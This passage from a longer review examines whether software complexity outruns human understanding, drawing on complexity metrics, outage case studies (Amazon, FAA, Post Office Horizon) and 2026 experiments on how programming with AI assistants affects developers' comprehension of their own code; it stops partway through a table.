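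The evidence against Lehman is weaker than it looks, because at least five of the eight studies measured only size. The researchers reasoned that if complexity makes each change harder, a program's growth should slow over the years. Linux's growth accelerated through the 1990s, so they concluded that complexity was not holding it back. This inference is weak because a popular project also attracts more programmers, and a thousand people can add more code than a hundred even if each of them finds the work harder. Lehman objected instead that the studies counted lines of code where he had counted modules, and he called Linux an anomaly.

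Israeli and Feitelson did measure complexity in their 2010 study of Linux, one of the eight. They found that McCabe's count of independent paths was falling on average across the kernel's functions, the small named pieces of a program that each do one job. The average fell because programmers kept adding small, simple functions. Suppose a program has ten functions that each score 20, and its programmers add 90 that each score 2. The average drops from 20 to 3.8, but the original ten are as hard to change as before.

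The law is also difficult to refute because it makes an exception for work that reduces complexity. Researchers can count rising complexity as support for the law and attribute falling complexity to such work. A fair test would have to record how much of this work programmers did, which a graph of a program's size cannot show.

The setting may matter more than the passage of time. In a 1988 doctoral thesis described by Herraiz and colleagues, Pirzada compared several branches of the Unix operating system. The commercial branch slowed down as Lehman predicted, while the versions that researchers maintained at Bell Labs and Berkeley grew rapidly. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure, which fits Lehman's point that managers postpone repairs nobody can see. Most later tests used open-source programs, because anyone can read their code. Outsiders can rarely study programs owned by institutions,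 like the patched-up ones that worried Weizenbaum. Herraiz and colleagues conclude that the law is not valid for open-source software. But few of the studies measured complexity, so a safer conclusion is that decay is avoidable and that nobody knows how common it is in private code.

### Measuring how hard code is to read

McCabe's measure, cyclomatic complexity, treats a function as a map of steps joined by arrows. The score is the number of arrows minus the number of steps, plus two. This function counts the emergency calls that waited longer than ten seconds:

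```
def count_late(calls):
    late = 0
    for call in calls:
        if call.wait > 10: late += 1
    return late
```

Its map has five steps: set the count to zero, look for another call, check how long it waited, add one, and return the total. One arrow leads from setting the count to looking for a call. Two arrows leave that step, one to the check and one to the end. Two more leave the check, one to the addition and one back to look for the next call. The last arrow leads from the addition back to looking for a call. With six arrows and five steps, the score is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Counting the two decisions and adding one gives the same answer more quickly. McCabe suggested that programmers keep each function's score to no more than about ten.

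A high complexity score should mean that people find the code hard to understand, but for a long time few researchers checked. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested this with 63 developers and 50 pieces of Java code. They tried 121 measures, including length, cyclomatic complexity, the readability of the comments and the developer's experience. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) report in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* that only one of the 121 correlated with the time people took, and only weakly, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 or −1 is a perfect one. Eight correlated weakly with developers' ratings of the code, the strongest at −0.13.

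Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested cognitive complexity, a newer measure that the company SonarSource designed to reflect how much effort code takes to read. It adds a penalty when one decision is nested inside another. Three "if" statements in a row score 3, but three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. McCabe's cyclomatic complexity is 4 for both versions. A menu with ten options has a cyclomatic complexity of 10 but a cognitive complexity of only 1, because a reader can understand it as a single list.

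The study combined data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Code with a higher complexity score took longer to understand, with an average correlation of 0.54 over nine experiments. If that figure is right, the score accounts for roughly 29% of the variation in time. The correlation with correct answers was only −0.13, probably because people took longer over harder code and got it right in the end. The correlation with ratings was −0.29.

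This is the best result any such measure has had, though it slightly overstates how well the measure works. The researchers averaged everyone's results for each piece of code before comparing them with the code's score. Averaging removes the differences between readers, which can be large, so the score would probably predict one developer's difficulty less well. Results also varied between experiments, with correlations for time ranging from −0.03 to 0.94. Six of the ten experiments used only students as participants.

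Brain scans have not produced a better measure so far. One of the ten experiments recorded brain activity while 16 students read 12 pieces of code, and found zero correlation between that activity and cognitive complexity. Norman Peitek and colleagues later scanned 19 programmers for *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021) and found that 41 complexity measures explained the programmers' responses only to a limited degree. The length of the text affected how much attention people paid, and the number of different names and symbols burdened their working memory. A function with no branches can therefore be tiring to read if it introduces 15 new names. The study was small and used short pieces of code, so its findings are only a lead for further research.

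For *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xin Xia and colleagues recorded what 78 professional developers did at their computers over a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of that time trying to understand programs, and senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones. The researchers inferred this from on-screen activity, so the figure is approximate.

Programmers may have spent about as much of their time on understanding code in 1979, so the 58% figure alone doesn't show that growing complexity is defeating them. That year, Fjeldstad and Hamlen reported that maintenance programmers spent about 47% of their time on understanding when they added features and 62% when they fixed faults. The two studies used such different methods that a comparison is rough at best. If the share really has stayed near half while programs grew enormously, developers have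 found ways to avoid reading most of the code, as we would expect if the engineers' view is right. They may also now understand a smaller part of each system for the same effort.

These experiments tested how well people understood short pieces of code read line by line, so they don't address the critics' strongest argument, which is about interactions between parts of a system. In Leveson's aviation example, every function in the software for the flaps and the stall warning could have scored 3, and the warning would still have come late. Finding out whether interactions defeat engineers requires looking at failures of whole systems.

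### Small mistakes behind large failures

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied a random sample of 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing or processing data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system.

These are the kind of programs in which Perrow would expect baffling accidents. Yet in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected and signalled an ordinary error but then handled it badly. Often nobody had thought much about the error-handling code. In 35% of the cases the mistake was trivial: a programmer had left that code empty, written only a reminder such as "TODO", or made the whole system shut down on any error. Yuan's team judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could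 have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also wrote a program to find the trivial mistakes and ran it on nine systems, where developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found.

The sequence of events leading to a failure was usually more complicated than the mistake at the end of it. About 77% of failures needed more than one event to set them off, and the events often had to happen in a particular order. Even so, three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures. Engineers could therefore study a failure in a system of hundreds of machines using only a few.

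The study is good evidence for the engineers' view, but Yuan's team needed to know the cause of each failure, so they worked from faults that developers had already diagnosed and repaired. This excluded failures that nobody could explain. The results also come from five similar programs, and an office computer cannot reproduce failures that depend on an aircraft or the staff of a telephone company.

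The cause of an outage is unknowable if no team could have found it beforehand with the methods and money available. It is knowable but unknown if a competent team could have found it but none did. In the remaining cases, somebody knew of the cause and did not act.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, began to disrupt websites and apps around the world. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintained the internet address for the DynamoDB database in northern Virginia. Many of Amazon's other services depend on that database.

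One program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new list of the machines that should answer at that address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. They ran independently, so that the system could survive the loss of one. Before starting, each Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use. The failure then happened in four steps:

1. One Enactor made this check but ran unusually slowly afterwards.
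2. The Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's address and replaced the new list with its old one, because its earlier check was out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted all the lists that were far out of date, including the one that was now in use.

DynamoDB's address then pointed to no servers, and none of the Enactors could repair it, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Amazon called the cause a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The spare Enactors were meant to make the system more reliable, but the failure could not have happened with only one. NASA's experimental aircraft had the same problem with its two versions of the control software.

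Amazon restored the address in less than three hours, but by then the trouble had spread to the service that rents out virtual machines. Software there keeps a lease on every physical server, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they finished and joined the queue again. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases. Customers could not start new virtual machines normally until about 14 hours after the outage began.

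Engineers could have found the race condition before the outage, but they hadn't. A reader can follow it in four steps, and model checkers are good at finding sequences like this. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that they had used one on another part of DynamoDB and found a fault that took 35 steps to appear. The jam in the leases is a better example for the critics, because it came from the interaction of two services and left expert operators without a plan. Amazon might have found it by rehearsing a long database failure at full scale, which would have been expensive but probably much cheaper than the outage.

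### The outages of November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the United States. It lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the agency's early account. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all of them landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the order.

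The trouble was in the network that connects controllers with distant radars and radio antennas, which was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. A modern web server would easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but the FAA's older equipment could not. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. At times the problem affected both the primary and the backup lines, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA leader to face Congress*, an Associated Press report.

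The excess traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado that day. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers at both sites and on about 60 similar routers elsewhere. Technicians stopped the failure before anyone had found its root cause, as TCS had done for its callers in the 911 outage.

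People with different interests have since offered different explanations. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a change from copper to fibre-optic cable. It said "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification" had not revealed the problem. The FAA had not yet confirmed this explanation when CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) reported it on 30 November.

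The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee that the cause was a bad installation on a flawed fibre-optic line. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) adds that Bedford was surprised one remote site could set off such a flood. A day later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and monitored the network poorly, and admitted that the FAA should have supervised the company better. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to look into L3Harris's performance, including what the company tested before deployment and what it disclosed.

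On L3Harris's account, the cause could have been discovered beforehand, but nobody had discovered it. But if the installers knew that the line was faulty, or if earlier tests had shown the incompatibility, somebody knew about the problem and did not act. Funk reports that a router installed in Amarillo, Texas, a few weeks earlier had also misbehaved. If that router was already sending excess traffic before 13 November, better monitoring could have given a warning.

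An incompatibility that years of testing had missed would reflect better on L3Harris than a careless installation. Duffy, who nearly doubled his request for FAA funding to $50 billion after the outage, has reasons to blame the contractor and the old equipment. The inspector general's findings should be more reliable than either account. L3Harris can fairly say it has moved thousands of sites and connections from copper to fibre largely without interruption, so people can usually change a very old and complicated network safely. But Leveson warns that a good record covers only the conditions people have already met.

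Microsoft had its own outage in mid-November, which cut people off from Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services around the world. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, say that Microsoft blamed a failure during a server upgrade and traced it to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, but said AI had not caused the outage. If Microsoft is right that the defect was latent, it belongs in the knowable but unknown group, but the only evidence for this is Microsoft's own account.

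The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified messages on 17 November, during what it called "scheduled routine maintenance". AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the authorities had called for urgent updates in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the resulting repairs, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

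Grantham-Philips and colleagues connect such cases to a wider race to repair software flaws before attackers can use them. AI tools are finding flaws faster, so organisations hurry their repairs, and hurried repairs cause failures of their own. Their report ties only the NSA's outage directly to this race, and neither the government nor the companies found any evidence that the outages were connected. Even so, an operator who has two days to install a repair, rather than two months, may not have time to test it on a copy of the system first. Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers may find the same flaw.

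Several of the November failures began when somebody changed a working system. The FAA's contractor was installing a router, Microsoft was upgrading servers, the NSA was doing maintenance, and Apple blamed an internal update for an App Store outage. How often people have to change a system may therefore matter as much as how complex it is. Showing that outages are becoming more common would take a count over many years, not a cluster of failures in one month.

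### Horizon

A system can also be opaque because the people who understand its faults keep quiet about them. In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as their own businesses, had to cover any shortfall the Post Office held them responsible for. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

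One Horizon fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. Someone recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not clear, so they kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded four transfers, totalling £32,000, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short. A subpostmaster could see only that the cash did not match the figure on the screen. A review that year found 112 similar cases over the previous five years, most of which had been corrected at the time.

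Fujitsu's engineers could see much more. They kept a log of known errors, and they could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2010 staff from both organisations discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that its original version was "not remotely robust". The public inquiry under Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version could make errors.

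English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained it.

The faults in Fujitsu's log that caused the injustice were known but not acted on. Other faults went undiscovered for years, so the system as a whole does not fit in one group. The answer also depends on whose knowledge counts, as Rosenberg would have expected, because a person on trial over a fault could not, for practical purposes, know about it even if an engineer had already written it down.

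The Dalmellington fault in Horizon was simple, and simpler software would not have helped anyone whose accuser withheld the error log. So although Horizon is sometimes used as a warning about complexity, it is much better evidence for Kroll's argument that opacity often results from choices by those who control a system. It also supports Rosenberg's warning about trust, because investigators and courts accepted the computer's figures over the word of hundreds of people with no previous record of dishonesty.

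### Data that would settle the dispute

None of these causes was clearly unknowable. People could have discovered the race condition at Amazon, the defect at Microsoft and the limit on Intrado's counter, but nobody had. The FAA's failure belongs either with these three or with the failures that somebody could have stopped. On this evidence, carelessness and secrecy do more damage than complexity that people cannot understand.

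Investigators can publish a cause only after they have found one, so a collection of explained failures will always make systems look understandable. Such a collection would leave out Toyota's unintended acceleration, because two expert teams could not settle what had happened.

Hindsight also makes defects look easier to find than they were. An engineer who knew where to look could have found Amazon's race condition in an afternoon, but before the outage it was one of a great many possible faults, and nobody knew which were real. Even very careful work leaves some defects behind, so a team may be able to find any particular defect but not all of them. This is the most persuasive form of the critics' case that survives the failure studies. It fits what Yuan's team found, because a trivial mistake can stay hidden until an unusual series of events triggers it.

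A public register of serious failures would help show who is right. Aviation authorities already investigate accidents in a standard way, and regulators could require something similar from the companies that run cloud services, banks and telephone networks. The register should include failures that nobody could explain. For each failure, it should record how long the diagnosis took, whether anyone had reported the fault earlier, and whether a recent change had triggered it. It would also need the size of each system and the number of changes its engineers made, because 20 failures in a million changes is a much lower rate than 20 in a thousand. If the time to diagnosis or the share of unexplained failures rose with size and complexity, after allowing for the money spent on maintenance, the critics would have good evidence.

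Researchers could also measure understanding before anything goes wrong. Since about 2010 Netflix has shut down parts of its live system to see whether the rest keeps working. Before each such experiment, the engineers could write down what they expect to happen, and someone else could score their predictions. On the engineers' view, each of them can be ignorant of most of the system, but the team's combined predictions must be good, including predictions about how the parts affect one another. If the combined predictions got steadily worse in larger systems, even when the team had plenty of time and full access to the code, that would be hard to blame on carelessness.

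## Whether people understand code less when AI writes it

Investigators usually learn what people didn't understand about a system only after it fails, but experimenters can find out sooner by asking people to explain code, look for faults in it or change it. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested people who had just programmed with AI. In each of the larger experiments, people who could leave the writing to AI understood the code less well, on average, than people who wrote more of it themselves. The size of the gap varied with what the researchers asked and how people had used the AI.

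### Errors planted in people's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared code that people had written by hand, code they had written with AI and code they had never seen. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java program by hand, wrote another with the help of an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The tasks included removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different kinds of customer. The researchers varied which task each person did by hand, with AI or not at all, so that an easy task would not favour one method.

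The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expect to be tested on their code may study it harder. Once a program passed the researchers' tests, they planted four errors in it, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a count that was off by one. The unseen program had five errors. Participants then looked for the errors by reading the code, without AI or any other tools.

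| Code | Errors found | Estimated seconds per error found | Average time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 | 24 min 41 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 | 14 min 31 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 | – |

The times in seconds are estimates adjusted for differences between people and tasks. They imply that, compared with their own code, people took 28% longer to find an error in AI-assisted code and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. (One sentence in the paper states the second comparison backwards.) The difference between people's own code and AI-assisted code was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

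Results for AI-assisted code were therefore closer to those for people's own code than to those for a stranger's. The share of errors found was about 60% of the way from the figure for unseen code to the figure for handwritten code, and the time taken was more than 80% of the way. People evidently learn something about the code when they read an AI's answer, correct it and fit it into a program.

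AI also saved people about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors afterwards. They would have to return to the program about 20 times before the extra reading took as long as the time saved. But they missed 20% of the errors in AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and one missed error in a working system can waste far more than ten minutes.

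Much of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs, but for 34% in the AI-assisted ones. If those averages apply to all the errors, then in both kinds of code people found roughly three-quarters of the errors they didn't remember. The test took place within the same session, and an advantage that depends on memory may shrink after a few months.

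Remembering how one wrote a program can still be useful. Five participants said that mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look for the planted errors. Others had learned little because they had hardly looked at the code. Ten admitted checking the AI's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

People had some sense of what they had missed. Of the 33 who rated their understanding before the search, 12 said they understood their own code better, three said they understood the AI-assisted code better, and 18 rated the two equally. Higher ratings went with faster searches. This slightly eases Storey's worry that teams overestimate what they know, although more than half reported no difference.

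### A game built by an agent

Oertel's participants used a chat and had to move any code they wanted into the program themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits files directly. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, used the agent. The others used a chatbot that ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, but could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of a few lines. Both groups had AI, so the main difference was whether the student or the agent put the program together.

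The students then answered questions about their own programs, which they could no longer see apart from any snippet in the question:

- When they had to pick out names that appeared in their code, chatbot users scored 79% and agent users 70%.
- When they had to say which of two equivalent snippets came from their program, chatbot users scored 96% and agent users 59%.
- When they had to identify the purpose of a piece of their code, chatbot users scored 86% and agent users 63%.
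- When they had to predict what would happen if a piece of code changed, chatbot users scored 75% and agent users 74%.

Guessing would give a score of 50% on the second type, so agent users recognised their own programs little better than chance. Memory could explain the first two gaps, but it explains the third less well, because those students had the code in front of them.

The two groups did about equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is important because maintenance requires something close to this. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. They also suggest that agent users may have understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. Each student answered only about three of these questions, so this result needs repeating.

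Agent users also had more code to learn. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because agent users had finished more of the task. The overall gap in understanding barely changed after adjusting for how well students had done the task.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colours for the symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot. Agent users did about as well as the others, with no significant difference (p = 0.71). In the researchers' statistical model, agent users' better starting programs raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, but their weaker understanding of those programs lowered their scores by about 20. This explanation for the similar scores is tentative, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not understanding.

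One round of changes may be too few to show the effects of understanding the code less. Agent users start ahead because their first version is better, but that advantage may disappear as the program grows, while the gap in understanding could remain. Storey's student team ran into trouble only after seven or eight weeks.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less. A teacher or manager who saw only the working page could not have told the two groups apart. Agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

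### Learning an unfamiliar library

Developers also have to learn new tools at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers, most of them professionals or freelancers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

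The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The quiz tested what people had learned about Trio, which is not quite the same as understanding the programs they had just written. A developer who never uses the library again loses little by not learning it, but one who has to repair the program six months later will need that knowledge or an AI that has it.

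Much of the learning seems to have come from making mistakes. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Some errors came from misusing Trio, so people could fix them only by working out how the library behaves. This agrees with what Oertel's participants said about learning from their own mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

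| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
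| Kept asking AI to check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%, so hardly anyone in the AI group scored near its overall average. Relying on the assistant did not always save time, since the people who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest.

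People who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so requiring developers to retype generated code would probably waste their time. The high scorers had either asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves.

### Explaining code before accepting it

The review of practitioners' writing mentioned an agent that makes developers explain its code before they can save it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested a similar rule on 78 novices, all students or recent graduates of short programming courses. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third, chosen at random, worked by hand, another third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the rest used it with an "explanation gate".

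The gate blocked each large piece of generated code until the participant had explained how it worked. A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5 and let the code through at 3 or above. To pass, people had to explain causes, such as that the program waits for the database before updating the screen, and not just say that a button adds a course to the list. After a failed attempt, GPT-4o generated questions that hinted at what was missing. People needed 2.4 attempts on average.

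Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and introduced a fault into everyone's program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and repair the fault. Each group had 26 people. Twenty of those who had used AI freely failed (77%), compared with 10 of those who had used the gate (39%) and 8 of those who had worked by hand (31%).

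People who used the gate took 65 minutes on average to build the application, 16 more than those who used AI freely, and their programs worked almost as well. Those who worked by hand used nearly the full 90 minutes and met only 42% of the requirements. Their lower failure rate is hard to interpret because they were repairing less complete programs.

However, the gate may have prepared people for this particular test. Its standard question was how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information a program keeps, and the planted fault was in that handling. Of those in this group who made the repair, 64% said the gate was the only reason they had known where to look. The experiment therefore shows that explaining a mechanism helps people repair that mechanism. Showing that it helps them understand the whole program would require planting faults in parts the question did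 not cover.

### Whether the way people use AI makes the difference

Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller experiments that found little or no difference in comprehension on average. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, 15 people working on existing code performed better with GitHub Copilot but understood the code no better. Alakmeh and colleagues compared 21 people with and without AI and found no major difference. Experiments this small could easily miss a gap like the one between handwritten and AI-assisted code in Oertel's study, so they are weak evidence that no such gap exists.

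Both studies did find that results varied with how people used the AI. In Qiao's experiment, the people who checked the AI's work often understood the code much better. In Alakmeh's, those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it. Oertel and colleagues also found that people who took more of their code from the AI, and who copied more of the task description into their prompts, were slower to find the planted errors.

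These comparisons share a weakness because people chose their own style, and those who ask good questions may be more curious or may already know more. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. But the first group had also done better on an earlier web programming test. The comparison of prompting styles is slightly better evidence, because its two groups started with similar knowledge. Students who rewrote the requirements in technical terms scored 74%, and those who pasted them in scored 65%.

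*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews research on AI and learning with this problem in mind. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign the style of help. In one, about a thousand school students were learning mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam.

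AI can also help people learn. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes that Fan describes, 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant, then took a supervised test on their own. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

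As Fan points out, none of this research randomly assigned how much thinking people did. Researchers can assign a tool that gives hints, but they can't make anyone think about the hints. Still, the explanation gate and the mathematics tutor both reduced the loss when researchers randomly assigned them, so it is reasonable to think that a tool's design can protect understanding, though the exact reason is uncertain.

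### Small tasks, students and older models

These experiments are stronger evidence that people can lose understanding than of how much they would lose in a company. The programs took about 15 to 90 minutes to write, and one person could read all of the code in a few minutes, so someone who accepted a program without reading it could catch up quickly. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of tasks this small but expected one in larger programs.

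Many participants were students or beginners. Experienced developers may recognise at a glance what a novice has to work out, or they may accept more code because they feel confident. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but all the participants were new to Trio.

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, about three-quarters of them software engineers, for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. Of those surveyed, 93% said AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand. Only 25% said they read every line of generated code before running it. Among those with up to seven years of experience, about one in ten did, compared with about half of those with eight or more. People who read more carefully reported accepting faulty code less often (correlation −0.53).

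These answers are self-reported, and failing to understand an AI's solution once doesn't show that it happens often. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work and asked each to explain or change part of what they had built. Their understanding depended more on whether they had written the code or whether it followed their team's shared conventions than on their seniority. Strict conventions may therefore help people follow code they did not write. If the conventions suit people as well as agents, this would help teams like the one at OpenAI, which enforces such rules automatically.

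The AI models in all four larger experiments were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Oertel's participants used Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off. The researchers gave it the grading task's description ten times, and its first attempt failed every time, so people had to help it. A current agent would probably finish any of these tasks without help. People would then meet fewer errors and have fewer reasons to look at the code, which would probably widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might instead narrow the gap by writing code closer to what people expect.

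Better models also change how much the gap matters. All the tests either took AI away or restricted it, but a developer in December 2026 can usually ask an agent to find a bug like a reversed plus sign. The experiments measure what people can do when the agent is unavailable or wrong, or when they need to judge its answer. They don't show how often those situations arise.

There is little evidence on longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except those with links to elite contest teams. Strong programmers may use AI to practise better, while others use it to avoid practice. But the study was observational, and solving contest puzzles is unlike maintaining a large system.

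The experiments also tested individuals, while Storey is concerned with what a team knows. If five people each understand a different fifth of a program, the team may manage well even though every member would do badly on a test of the whole. AI could also leave all five ignorant of the same difficult part, and their average score would not show that either.

Developers often maintain programs they didn't write. Borg and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which new developers took over code written with AI. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that they found no systematic disadvantage compared with code written without it. If so, the loss is mainly in what the original developers know, rather than in how hard the code is for newcomers. By Naur's account that loss is still serious, because newcomers learn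 a program's theory from the people who built it.

### A study that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would follow working teams for at least a year while they used current agents. Whenever a team started a new component, researchers would randomly assign the component one of three rules. Under the first, developers would write the code themselves and use AI only to answer questions. Under the second, an agent would write the code and developers would accept it as they saw fit. Under the third, an agent would write the code, but developers would have to explain each change before accepting it. Each team would build components under all three rules, so researchers could compare a team with itself, as Oertel and colleagues compared each person with themselves.

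Every few months, the teams would predict the effects of proposed changes, make some of those changes and repair planted faults, partly with AI and partly without it. The researchers would score each team's combined answers and test people who had joined since the component was built. Fan proposes a related study of individuals. It would link records of how people use AI to their results on later tests without it, and would randomly vary the kind of help the AI gives.

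The rules would be hard to enforce. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. A company could reduce the problem by recording which tool produced each change. The company would also need to include a few hundred components across many teams, because a gap as small as Oertel's would otherwise be hard to distinguish from chance.

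If teams repaired agent-written components as well as components they wrote themselves, both with and without AI, the fear of cognitive debt would be largely mistaken. If they did worse even with AI, the critics would be right about ordinary work as well as emergencies. The experiments so far suggest that teams would more likely do well with AI and badly without it. In that case, the loss of understanding would matter most for systems that people must be able to repair when the AI fails, such as the one that routes 911 calls.

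## Whether AI-written code is more complex and outruns human review

In the experiments on understanding, one person could read a whole program in a few minutes. Teams that let AI write most of their code may have more code than their members can read, and it may also be harder to follow than code written by people.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

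In April 2026 active developers proposed an average of 44.3 changes each, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. He and his colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so they cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

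The total number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
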